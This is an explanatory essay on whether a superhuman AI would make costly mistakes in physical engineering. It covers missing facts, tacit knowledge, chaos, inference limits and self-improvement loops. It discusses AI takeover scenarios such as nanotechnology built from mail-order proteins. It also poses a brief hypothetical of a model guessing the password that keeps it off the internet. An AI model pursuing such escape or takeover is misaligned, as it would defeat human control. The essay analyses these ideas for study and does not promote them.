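# Would a superhuman AI make costly mistakes in physical engineering?

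## The argument and the terms it uses

Many AI researchers expect systems that reason better than any human expert, and some expect those systems to help build even better ones. Such a system might not be as good at making physical things, such as engines, chips and factories, because it may lack facts that engineers need. Some of these facts are not in any book or database because nobody has measured them or written them down.

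Suppose a firm asks an AI to design a new kind of jet engine and gives it every published paper, patent and materials handbook on the subject. The handbooks list the strength of the turbine alloy, which laboratories measured on small, clean samples. They contain nothing about how blades from this firm's foundry will hold up after 300 hours in a gas mixture that no earlier engine has produced. The AI picks the most plausible figure and the firm builds the engine. After 280 hours a blade snaps and wrecks the engine. Testing a single blade in a furnace for two weeks would have exposed the weakness.

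The imaginary engine illustrates most of the terms used in the debate. The ageing of the blades is a *missing fact*, something true about the world that affects whether a design will work and that the AI does not know. If the foundry's best caster has a way of pouring the metal that prevents flaws, and has never written it down, that practical skill is *tacit knowledge*. The wreck is a *costly error*, meaning a physical failure that loses substantial money, time or equipment, or does harm, and that a cheaper test or a safer design could have avoided. A prototype breaking on a cheap test stand, where the engineers half expected it to break, is not a costly error, because such failures are how they learn about the design.

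Forecasts of what advanced AI could do, including the worst ones, depend partly on how often it would make such errors. Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* complains that people who predict an AI takeover often point to advanced nanotechnology, self-improvement or superhuman manipulation without much detail, when all of these might run into physical limits. But an AI that makes mistakes could still be dangerous. The LessWrong post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* suggests that an AI competent enough to dominate people could also kill them by accident, by bungling some very advanced physics.

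### Merely superhuman AI

The argument is about a *merely superhuman AI*, one that reasons better than the best human experts but has finite computing power and only the information that people have given it or it has gathered. This kind of AI is easy to confuse with two more powerful beings.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and can analyse it all, so that nothing about the future is uncertain to it. An AI with unlimited computing power would still have to learn about the world by observing it. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that such an AI would fall well short of Laplace's intelligence, because every instrument has finite precision, and in chaotic systems such as the weather a tiny error in the starting measurement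 grows until the forecast is useless. Any limit on an AI with unlimited computing power also applies to one with less.

Unlimited computing power would still help the engine designer a great deal. The AI could work through every pattern of pores and cracks that a cast blade might contain, and perhaps find a shape that survives nearly all of them. But it could not tell which pattern is inside a particular blade. A merely superhuman AI has the same problem, and also lacks the computing power to run some calculations it knows how to do.

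None of this shows that the AI will fail. Human engineers don't know everything either, and most of their bridges stand. The argument has to rest on specific facts that the AI lacks and cannot work around, and that determine whether the design works.

### Recursive self-improvement and its two loops

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI again. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far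 behind.

For anyone worried about missing facts, the weak point in Good's syllogism is the claim that design is an intellectual activity. Designing an engine takes intellect, but the designer also works from test results, which the syllogism leaves out. The rest of the paper includes them. Good expected the people building the first such machine to find the right settings by "successive approximation", using speculation, theory and experiment. He also thought the machine would learn from experience through its connections to the outside world, and remarked that a machine could improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. He never discussed how much experiment the later, machine-designed machines would need, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

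The term "recursive self-improvement" now has a broad meaning. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI creates a second and the second creates a third. Ord applies the term whether humans do nearly all the work or none of it, whether the AI edits its own files or builds a new system, and whether progress explodes, merely speeds up or fizzles. On this definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way. Ord's examples include AI that finds better methods for training neural networks, AI that designs a faster way to multiply matrices, and AI that writes code for its successors.

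All of those examples belong to the *software loop*, in which AI improves through better algorithms, code and training data on existing computers. In the *hardware loop*, it improves through better chips, factories, robots and power supply. The jet engine belongs to the hardware loop only if it is used for something like driving a generator at a data centre. A bad idea in the software loop usually ends as a failed training run, which wastes computer time and money but leaves the computers intact. In the hardware loop, a bad idea can result in a chip factory that turns out faulty chips for months. The loops also differ in how long one cycle takes, which Ord calls the generation time.

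### The five premises

People who think physical errors would hold back self-improvement rarely set out the whole argument. The argument needs five premises to get from missing facts to slower AI progress, and each has a natural reply.

1. The AI lacks facts that matter. The examples in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, an answer to Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts of very fast progress, are the tacit knowledge in people's brains and the properties of objects that video footage does not reveal. Better algorithms would not supply these, because a computer "can't learn from what isn't there". The reply is that existing records hold much more than people have so far got out of them.

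2. The AI cannot get these facts by thought or calculation alone. Rereading the handbook will not reveal what is inside the foundry's blades. The reply, which Kaj Sotala makes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* after reviewing research on human expertise, is that the limits to prediction are real but AI could still improve substantially on people at mental simulation and pattern recognition.

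3. Acting without the facts produces errors. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* separates knowing that something is so from knowing how to do it, and grants that the former cuts down the failures on the way to the latter, while insisting that know-how is what counts. The reply is that an AI with good calibration, whose confidence matches how often it is right, would notice that it does not know how the blades age, and would test one or leave a wide margin.

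4. Errors in physical things are costly. Programmers can restore a broken file from a backup, but somebody has to rebuild a wrecked engine, and people may have been standing next to it. The reply is that an AI can arrange to make most of its errors on small, cheap parts, many of them at once.

5. The costs fall on the process that improves AI. Wrecked engines slow AI progress only if AI progress was waiting for engines, or for other things that fail in the same way. The reply is that the software loop may be enough by itself, in which case AI could become far more capable before any new factory or robot has to work.

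The first four premises concern engineering in general. Someone could accept all four, expect many wrecked prototypes, and still expect AI to improve very fast on existing computers.

Each premise can also be partly true, and the effects multiply. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 unrecorded facts matter to a project. If the AI can infer or simulate nine tenths of them, 100 remain. If it recognises nine tenths of those as gaps and runs tests before committing money, 10 are left to cause errors. If only one in five of those errors affects something AI research depends on, two affect the loop of self-improvement. If the AI instead handles only half the facts at each of the first two steps, 250 are left to cause errors, and 50 of those errors affect the loop. The conclusion can therefore shrink a lot without any premise being refuted outright, and a serious problem can remain even if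 no premise is fully true.

### Kelly and "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the best-known early version of the complaint in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He criticized a scenario in which a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more hours, and emails orders for proteins to a dozen laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thought this scenario confused intelligence with work. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

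Kelly makes two separate complaints in the essay. The first is that the necessary data do not exist yet. Kelly claims that particle physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. That goes too far, since smarter physicists could presumably find things in old collider data that everyone else had missed. The complaint is more convincing for ageing, where Kelly thinks biologists are nowhere near having enough data.

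The second complaint is that experiments take time. An experiment on living cells takes days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed, and curing ageing would take many generations of such experiments. When each generation depends on the results of the last, adding laboratories does not speed up the work. This is *serial time*, time that cannot be saved by working in parallel. Kelly's best cases are biological, and it is unclear how far they apply to machines. Engineers can shorten a 300-hour blade test only if they find a reliable way to age the metal faster, which they sometimes do.

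Nine years later, in *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) responded to people who would replace experiments with simulations. He argued that a simulation runs faster than the thing it imitates only by leaving something out, and that checking whether the omission matters takes real time. He also argued that inventing new kinds of minds would take experiments, data, and trial and error as well as thought. If so, even the software loop cannot run on reasoning alone, though its experiments would mostly be training runs on computers, which need no foundry.

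### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Six weeks after *Thinkism* appeared, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long argument on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected an AI to pull far ahead of everything else over weeks or hours, then produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology built from proteins ordered online with a 72-hour turnaround.

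He argued from feedback, using a bond as his example. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner reinvests it, the rate of growth is proportional to the amount accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking feeds its output back into its input in the same way. Yudkowsky drew only a qualitative conclusion, that self-improvement should either slow to a halt or accelerate rapidly, with few outcomes in between. He did not believe that anyone could predict a real AI's path from such equations.

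Hanson cited the precedent of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly in order to build better tools. The team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse and had working hypertext, but it never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He also argued that factory producers often do not know how they achieve the quality they do, and would automate more if they knew. This is close to the premise that important facts are missing from the record. The standard reply to that premise is Yudkowsky's view that people fail to use the experimental data they already have efficiently.

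Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart's tools had improved too small a part of the work. In Sotala's summary of the debate, which the book includes, a 50% improvement to something that makes up 5% of a system's performance raises the whole by only 2.5%, but if it makes up half, the whole improves by 25%. Engelbart had sped up typing and editing, while an AI would speed up thought itself. But by the same arithmetic, faster thought saves little time when physical tests take up most of a project. If a hardware project takes 10 days of thinking and 90 days of tests, an AI that thinks infinitely fast and changes nothing else finishes in 90 days instead of 100. To do much better, it would need fewer or quicker tests.

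The debate offers little evidence about physical errors, which were not its main subject. Hanson mainly objected to the idea that a single project would leave the rest of the world behind. In the most relevant exchange, he suggested that taking over the world might need more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why it should, since ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson replied that his point was how much intelligence the scenario assumed, since a week-old machine would have to know enough to turn those proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. Ribosomes are a reason to think such an industry is physically possible, but that leaves open whether an AI could get one working on the first attempt.

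### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The strong form of the argument concludes that physical errors would prevent rapid self-improvement, while the weak form concludes only that they would delay it. The two are easy to confuse, and Kelly's 2008 essay *Thinkism* does so. It begins by telling readers that they need not worry about the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI transforms technology beyond recognition, in their lifetimes. It then grants that a super AI would speed up science. Slow experiments are a reason to expect some delay, but a lifetime is much longer than, for example, the two and a half years that ten three-month rounds of experiments would take.

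How much the weak form matters depends on what counts as rapid. Four 300-hour blade tests, run one after another, take 50 days. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of "weeks or hours" that relies on new hardware, but it makes little difference to whether AI will transform industry within ten years.

The strong form is also much harder to prove. It requires showing that the software loop stalls too, or soon runs out of gains without new hardware, and that neither better inference nor better experiments can get around the obstacle. The weak form requires only one missing fact that AI progress has to wait for and that takes real time to learn. It can hold even if the AI makes no costly mistakes, because an AI that tests the blade first still has to wait for the furnace test.

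## Which facts about the world an AI could lack

An engineer can lack five kinds of fact: a law of nature, a measured property of a material, the present state of a particular object, the tacit knowledge of people who already do the job, and a phenomenon that nobody has thought to look for. An AI would fill these gaps in different ways, and the time needed would range from an afternoon to possibly years.

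### Laws of nature

An engineer in 1900 could not have designed a laser. Lasers depend on stimulated emission, in which light makes an excited atom give off more light of the same kind, and Einstein did not propose this process until 1917.

Engineers are rarely in that position now. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists already know the laws underlying everyday life, which are the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Each theory of this type specifies the energies and interaction strengths at which it applies. Once experiments have confirmed it in that range, physicists can expect it to keep working there, even if a deeper theory replaces it elsewhere. Physicists still don't know what dark matter is, but engineers don't need to know that to design a turbine.

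Carroll's claim doesn't extend to higher-level regularities, such as how fast a crack grows in a given steel, which nobody derives from particle physics. The physicist James Hartle points out in *Essays* (2018) that a cat, a cannonball and an economics textbook all fall from a building with the same acceleration. Knowing this teaches us very little about cats or economics. A law describes how things change from one moment to the next, but someone still has to find out what the things are and what state they start in.

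### A block of silicon and the name of a cat

Silicon's band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the crystal cannot have, affects what light a solar cell absorbs and how a transistor behaves. An AI that has read a handbook knows the measured value for a pure crystal at room temperature, about 1.1 electronvolts. For a material that nobody has made yet, the AI would have to calculate the band gap or get someone to make the material and measure it, and exact quantum calculations take far too much computation for most materials.

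Suppose someone asks an AI for the band gap of a particular block of silicon. Even if the AI could solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly, it would still need to know whether the block is crystalline or amorphous (with its atoms in disorder), which impurities it contains and how much of each, and its temperature and pressure. It couldn't derive these facts from theory alone, because they depend on the block's history.

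How much the ignorance matters depends on which property the AI needs to know. If the block is ordinary crystalline silicon in a warm room, the handbook figure for the band gap will be close, and a few degrees either way make little difference. But electrical conductivity depends heavily on purity. One phosphorus atom for every million silicon atoms makes the crystal conduct roughly a million times better, so a wrong guess about purity could ruin a design. A technician can measure the conductivity in minutes by passing a current through the block and reading the voltage.

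Some facts have almost no connection with anything the AI has seen. Suppose an employee of an AI company spends a week chatting with a new model, which then gets one chance to guess the password that keeps it off the internet. The chat helps a bit, because the model could probably work out the employee's native language, age and education, which affect the passwords people choose. Then the model learns from a note that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The employee's parents adopted the cat from a stranger who had already named it, so the model would have to work out the taste in cat names of someone the family met once, 20 years ago.

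If the name N is independent of the chat C, then P(N | C) = P(N), and the model can do no better than guess the most common name for a cat. If 2% of cats have that name (an invented figure), the model succeeds 2% of the time, and so would a model a thousand times smarter. Either model would do much better if it could make a few hundred guesses or ask the employee about childhood pets. The puzzle is hard because it rules out both. Engineers can usually ask questions or try again, though doing so is sometimes expensive.

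### Tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Collins (2000) divides tacit knowledge, like the foundry caster's way of pouring metal, into five types. First, people may keep a trick to themselves, or a journal may have no room for it. Second, they may not realise that the other person needs to be told something. Third, some things have to be shown directly, because words and photographs don't convey them. Fourth, experts do some things right without noticing that they matter. Fifth, people have some abilities, like speaking their native language grammatically, without knowing how they do it. Scientists can pass on all five types by working together in a laboratory.

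His first case was a new type of carbon dioxide laser that British laboratories were trying to copy around 1970. He recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the journals contained very good information about how to build one, but everybody who worked from the articles alone failed. The circuit diagram showed a lead running from a large capacitor to the top electrode, but didn't show that the lead had to be short. People naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This required a long lead, whose inductance (its opposition to changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. Those who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

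An AI might have avoided this mistake. Textbooks explained the inductance of a wire long before 1970, and a designer who patiently calculated the effect of every wire could have found the problem. The articles didn't show which of the many details were worth calculating, but an AI can check more details than a person can.

Sapphire is a harder case for the AI. A team at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals had a quality factor, or Q, of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature, meaning that a crystal keeps vibrating for a very long time. Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with this property. But for about 20 years nobody outside Moscow measured a Q above roughly 5 × 10⁷, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried.

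To measure Q, experimenters hang a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating, and time how fast the vibration dies away. Friction between the thread and the crystal drains energy and makes the measured Q too low. The Russians had published that a fatty film on the thread was important, and had even suggested pork fat, but the right amount was hard to judge. Too much grease let the crystal wobble, while too little made the thread stick and slip. Experimenters judged the amount by the band of grease the thread left behind. The visiting Russian expert sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin.

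In the same episode, the results depended on the condition of one particular crystal. The visitor left it in Glasgow, and the group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that this crystal was worse than he had told them. In June 1999, after another week of work with him and a different crystal, they measured a Q above 10⁸.

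Collins blames tacit knowledge for only part of the 20-year delay. Western scientists also had few ties with the Moscow group, some doubted its results, and they could not rule out that the Russian crystals were special. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using tungsten wire, so visiting was not the only way to succeed. An AI could also reinvent a skill nobody had taught it, but it would need crystals, a vacuum chamber and probably a great many runs. The Glasgow physicists thought they had mainly learned patience from their visitor, who would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a low reading.

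Companies run into this problem when they copy their own factories. In *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, STVP, an Intel executive describes giving every chip factory the same equipment, recipe, air conditioning, tiles and even paint. McDonald writes in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* that early processes had few enough variables that engineers could easily find out why a transfer had gone wrong, but this became harder as the number grew. Intel also wanted products from all its sites to behave alike, but matching the paint makes most sense if nobody is sure which differences matter. Copying everything lets the firm transfer knowledge it cannot state, but an AI with a new factory design would have nothing to copy.

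Knowledge that people once had can also become unavailable. Researchers at the American standards agency NIST examined recovered pieces of an F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. They had no information about its materials and had to identify them with specialised microscopes. They suspected that the manufacturer never had to disclose the alloys, or that somebody had lost the records. Yet the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, had run a programme to preserve knowledge of how to build the engine, as Day describes in *A mighty thunderous silence*. An AI could order the same microscope work to identify an alloy, but that might not reveal how a welder kept a joint from cracking.

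### Phenomena nobody was looking for

In the late 1970s, some of Intel's memory chips began to make random errors. A stored one would turn into a zero, or a zero into a one, with no damage to the chip. Peterson calls this a serious industrial problem in *Radiation-induced errors in memory chips*. Two Intel researchers, May and Woods, found the cause in 1978. Rauch explains in *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits* that the ceramic lid of the package contained traces of uranium and thorium, which gave off alpha particles that changed the stored bits.

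Physicists had understood alpha particles for decades, so the engineers weren't missing a law of physics. Some evidence already existed too. During six months in 1976, staff at Los Alamos logged 152 memory errors in a Cray-1 supercomputer, but they didn't know the cause and hadn't asked whether particles were responsible. *First record of single event upset on the ground* later attributed those errors to neutrons from the atmosphere.

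Better reasoning could help a lot here. An AI could list everything that might disturb a memory cell, work out how little charge a small cell holds, and consider whether a single stray particle could flip it. Someone would still have to measure the uranium in the lid, but the AI would know to request the measurement. It is hard to estimate how many other phenomena such a search would miss, because we know only about the ones that people eventually found.

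Engineers can also know about a problem and still be surprised by its severity. The F-1 rocket engine first ran at its rated thrust for the full duration in May 1962. A month later, a disturbance in the combustion blew both fuel lines off an engine and destroyed it, and ten more such episodes followed, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*. Rocket engineers already knew that combustion could become unstable, but they had not seen it happen so violently.

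In ordinary engineering, where physicists know the relevant laws, most missing facts probably concern materials and particular objects. These facts are numerous, but an AI can usually list them in advance and have someone measure them. Tacit knowledge matters most when the AI has to take over or reproduce a process that people already run, such as a chip factory. Unsuspected phenomena are likely to be rarer, but people don't plan tests for them, so they may first discover them in an expensive machine.

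### Chaos

Measurements of a chaotic system quickly lose their value for prediction, unlike measurements of the silicon, which stay accurate for a long time. In Heninger and Johnson's weather example, a detailed simulation does worse after about ten days than a guess based on the local historical climate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* gives the usual formula for how a small error grows:

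δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error in the starting measurement, δ(t) is the error after time t, and λ is the average rate at which nearby starting points move apart. If λ is positive, the error grows exponentially until it is about as large as the system allows. If λ is negative, the error shrinks.

A forecaster who can tolerate an error of size Δ can therefore see ahead for a time

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

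Suppose errors double every day, so that λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. Instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by ln(1000)/0.69, or about ten days. Extending it by another ten days requires instruments a million times more precise than the originals. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns.

Heninger (2023) works out a case in which a prediction loses all its precision. A pinball bounces without friction between three round disks, each of radius R = 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. If the ball's path is off by a small distance db, the disk's curvature changes the angle at which the ball strikes it by dθ, which is at least db/R. Reflection doubles this angular error, so when the ball reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least 2L dθ, and therefore by at least (2L/R) db. Here 2L/R = 5, so after N bounces the error has grown at least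 5ᴺ times.

For a ball bouncing between disks, an error in its starting position the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the position more precisely can't improve the prediction much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. More thinking doesn't help either, since the geometry is already simple.

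The limit on prediction is less certain for real weather than for ideal pinball. Meteorologists have usually put it at about two weeks, because they think errors at small scales grow especially fast and then spread to larger ones. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that view using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared the model's forecast with the actual weather and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts, tuned against 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill was still detectable at 33.

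They could only do this because they already knew the outcome. Some of the tuning also compensated for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. When they ran GraphCast from pairs of nearly identical starting points, the gap between the two forecasts still doubled about once a day. So the atmosphere may be predictable for longer than two weeks, but a forecaster would need starting conditions that nobody yet knows how to find in time.

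### Why chaos matters less for a bridge

Engineers seldom need the kind of prediction that chaos rules out. A bridge designer needs to know how strong the worst gust in a century is likely to be, but not when it will come. Heninger and Johnson grant that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events are not, and that a superintelligence could predict these statistics better than people can. They make exceptions for systems whose statistics drift unpredictably and systems whose long-run behaviour depends on how they started. A bridge designer who relies on old wind records is assuming that neither problem is serious at the site.

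Engineers can also choose to build things in which small errors shrink over time. When a lorry crosses a well-designed bridge, the deck sways a little and friction in the structure makes the swaying die away. Here λ is negative, so a small error in the engineer's estimate of the initial push leads to an even smaller error in the predicted sway a minute later. The designer must check that wind cannot feed energy into the swaying faster than friction removes it, but can do this without forecasting the weather.

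Even where chaos is unavoidable, people can sometimes control what they cannot predict. Heninger concludes that without prediction nobody can plan a strategy that performs consistently well, but also observes that professional pinball players do well by keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the board. One commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong version of the essay, thinks this observation undermines the argument, because fast control can make up for poor prediction by correcting errors before they grow. The commenter's example is a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds a turbulent plasma in place with magnetic fields and uses fast control systems to keep correcting the plasma's behaviour.

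In most engineering, the goal is to keep a machine working, and fast control can do that without an exact forecast of the machine's behavior. But fast control needs sensors in the right places, actuators strong enough to act in time, and some knowledge of which disturbances to expect. Operators still sometimes lose control of tokamak plasmas. An AI designing a new reactor would not need to predict the exact path of every swirl in the plasma, but it would need to know how quickly the dangerous ones grow.

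## How much can be inferred from existing records

An AI that lacks a fact may not need to measure it, because people may have recorded something else from which it can be inferred. Intel's engineers, for example, could have worked out from the tiny charge in a memory cell that a stray particle might flip the stored bit. The argument that a superhuman AI would make costly mistakes depends on such inferences soon running out. *That Alien Message*, a short story Yudkowsky published in May 2008, makes the boldest claim to the contrary.

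### Three frames of a falling apple

The average person in the story has an IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin flickering in a pattern that transmits one bit per second. After about seven weeks people have received 4,194,304 bits, which they recognise as a grid of 512 by 256 cells. After years of work, many of them believe the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Two more grids arrive at ten-year intervals, and physicists use them to work out how the objects move. They learn little from the fourth grid, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

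Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein wasted nearly all the information his senses gave him. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He says it might even guess the theory from a single frame that showed a bent blade of grass.

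He accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred. One extra bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and it provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people achieve. To reach it, an AI would need infinite computing power to try every possible set of simple laws, and a merely superhuman AI would not have that much.

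The number of bits isn't the problem for the webcam. One frame from a cheap camera contains about seven million of them. The trouble is that almost none of them help to choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's. Call the frames D, relativity R and Newton's theory N. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the theories after the AI has seen the frames:

P(R | D) / P(N | D) = [P(D | R) / P(D | N)] × [P(R) / P(N)]

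If both theories predict the same pixels, the ratio in the first bracket is 1, and the pixels don't change the odds. Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of reasoning that Yudkowsky uses as his standard, sets the starting odds by simplicity. Each extra bit that a theory needs when written as a program roughly halves its probability. If relativity needs 100 more bits than Newton's theory (an invented figure), the odds in its favour are less than one in 10³⁰, so the AI would have no reason to favour relativity even if it had thought of it.

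The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in 2023, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal grants that the AI would learn a great deal from the first few frames. It might learn that the apple is a solid object moving in three dimensions, and then that it is accelerating. But frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20. Even Newton's theory is hard to infer from the video, because two apples falling side by side show no sign of the attraction it predicts between all masses. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, this force would move each apple by roughly a nanometre. (Titotal's figure is about a tenth of that, but the argument holds either way.)

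More video would not help much, since the breeze might also push the apples slightly together or apart. Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between two balls in the 1790s. The AI could also explain the fall more simply by supposing that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Finally, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass pictured in the post are computer graphics, produced by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

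Despite the spaceship objection, the frames do contain a hint for a reasoner who suspects that the resemblance between gravity and acceleration is more than a coincidence. Einstein began his route to general relativity with the observation that the two are locally impossible to tell apart. titotal also attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky wrote, taking him to mean that the AI would give relativity a decently high probability. But the stronger claim is the one that matters for engineering, because no firm can build on an idea that is only somewhere on a very long list.

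A pseudonymous computer scientist makes the same point without any physics in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*. If someone says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence, however great, can tell from this whether the third is male or female. Any set of data has a "maximum inference", and if the data fit several possible worlds equally well, more thinking will not identify the real one.

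The post adds that an AI would often fall short of this maximum, because some answers take too many steps to work out even when the data determine them. For example, a map of a few hundred cities determines the shortest route through them, but checking every route would take longer than the age of the universe. The example is slightly weak, because mathematicians have methods that avoid checking every route, and in 2006 they used them to find the shortest tour of 85,900 points. Good reasoning can sometimes avoid a calculation that looks hopeless, but it can't make up for the missing sibling.

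The same post argues that a superintelligence with no prior knowledge is probably impossible, because intelligence consists largely of stored, reusable patterns. If so, the apple debate is about an AI that knows much less than one that would design an engine, which would start with the physics textbooks.

### Archimedes, the Victorians and a model without Newton

Three other thought experiments give the reasoner much more than three frames, but less than modern science. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, asks why Archimedes did not discover relativity. Archimedes was probably as clever as Gauss or Einstein, but he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, a long series of planetary observations, and the result of the Michelson-Morley experiment, which in 1887 failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether that physicists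 thought carried light. On Luuk's imaginary scale, where prehistoric knowledge is 0 and relativity is 1,000, Archimedes stood at about 150 and Einstein at 950. Luuk thinks no amount of intelligence would have let Archimedes reach relativity in one lifetime.

This list mixes two kinds of obstacle. A good enough mathematician could invent algebra and calculus alone, and Archimedes got part of the way to calculus. An AI that did several centuries' worth of mathematics in a week would not lack them for long. The planetary data and the result of the 1887 experiment had to come from observation, so only they support the claim that thought cannot supply missing facts.

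In 2025 the blogger juggins proposed a version that removes the mathematical obstacle by giving nineteenth-century physicists a superhuman mathematician to help them. How far they would get depends on the date. By 1890 they had Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. They also knew that Mercury's orbit was turning about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. That is most of what Einstein used, so the mathematician might well have found both special and general relativity decades early.

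Existing records held evidence of radioactivity decades before Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896, when a uranium salt fogged a wrapped photographic plate. In the late 1850s, the photographer Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor reported that uranium salts darkened photographic plates in the dark, but hardly anybody followed it up. A mathematician in 1890 could not have predicted the effect from any known equation, but one who read the old journals thoroughly would have known which experiment to repeat.

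In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) imagine training a modern AI model on the usual quantity of text, but containing only pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. The example illustrates a possible "abstraction barrier", which would stop AI trained on human writing from forming concepts that humans have not formed. They treat the barrier as an open question, and suggest that learning through interaction with the world might overcome it.

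Newton complicates this argument because he started with only pre-Newtonian books. He got from Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies to universal gravitation with fairly little new data. So the thought experiment casts doubt on how today's models learn, but is weaker evidence about what the records contained.

Researchers have begun to train language models only on old text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model whose knowledge ended in 1911 could find general relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). *Introducing talkie* suggests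 that researchers could test whether such models arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

These models are small, so if they fail the test, that will be only weak evidence about a superhuman AI. The leading models can't be used for the test either, because their training data includes the answers. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge stopped earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

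Even a clear result would not apply to most engineering, because all three thought experiments are about discovering new laws, which engineers rarely need to do. Luuk gives another example that is closer to their work, arguing that no AI could have determined the structure of DNA from what people knew before X-ray crystallography. The laws of chemistry allowed many structures, and somebody had to find out which one DNA has.

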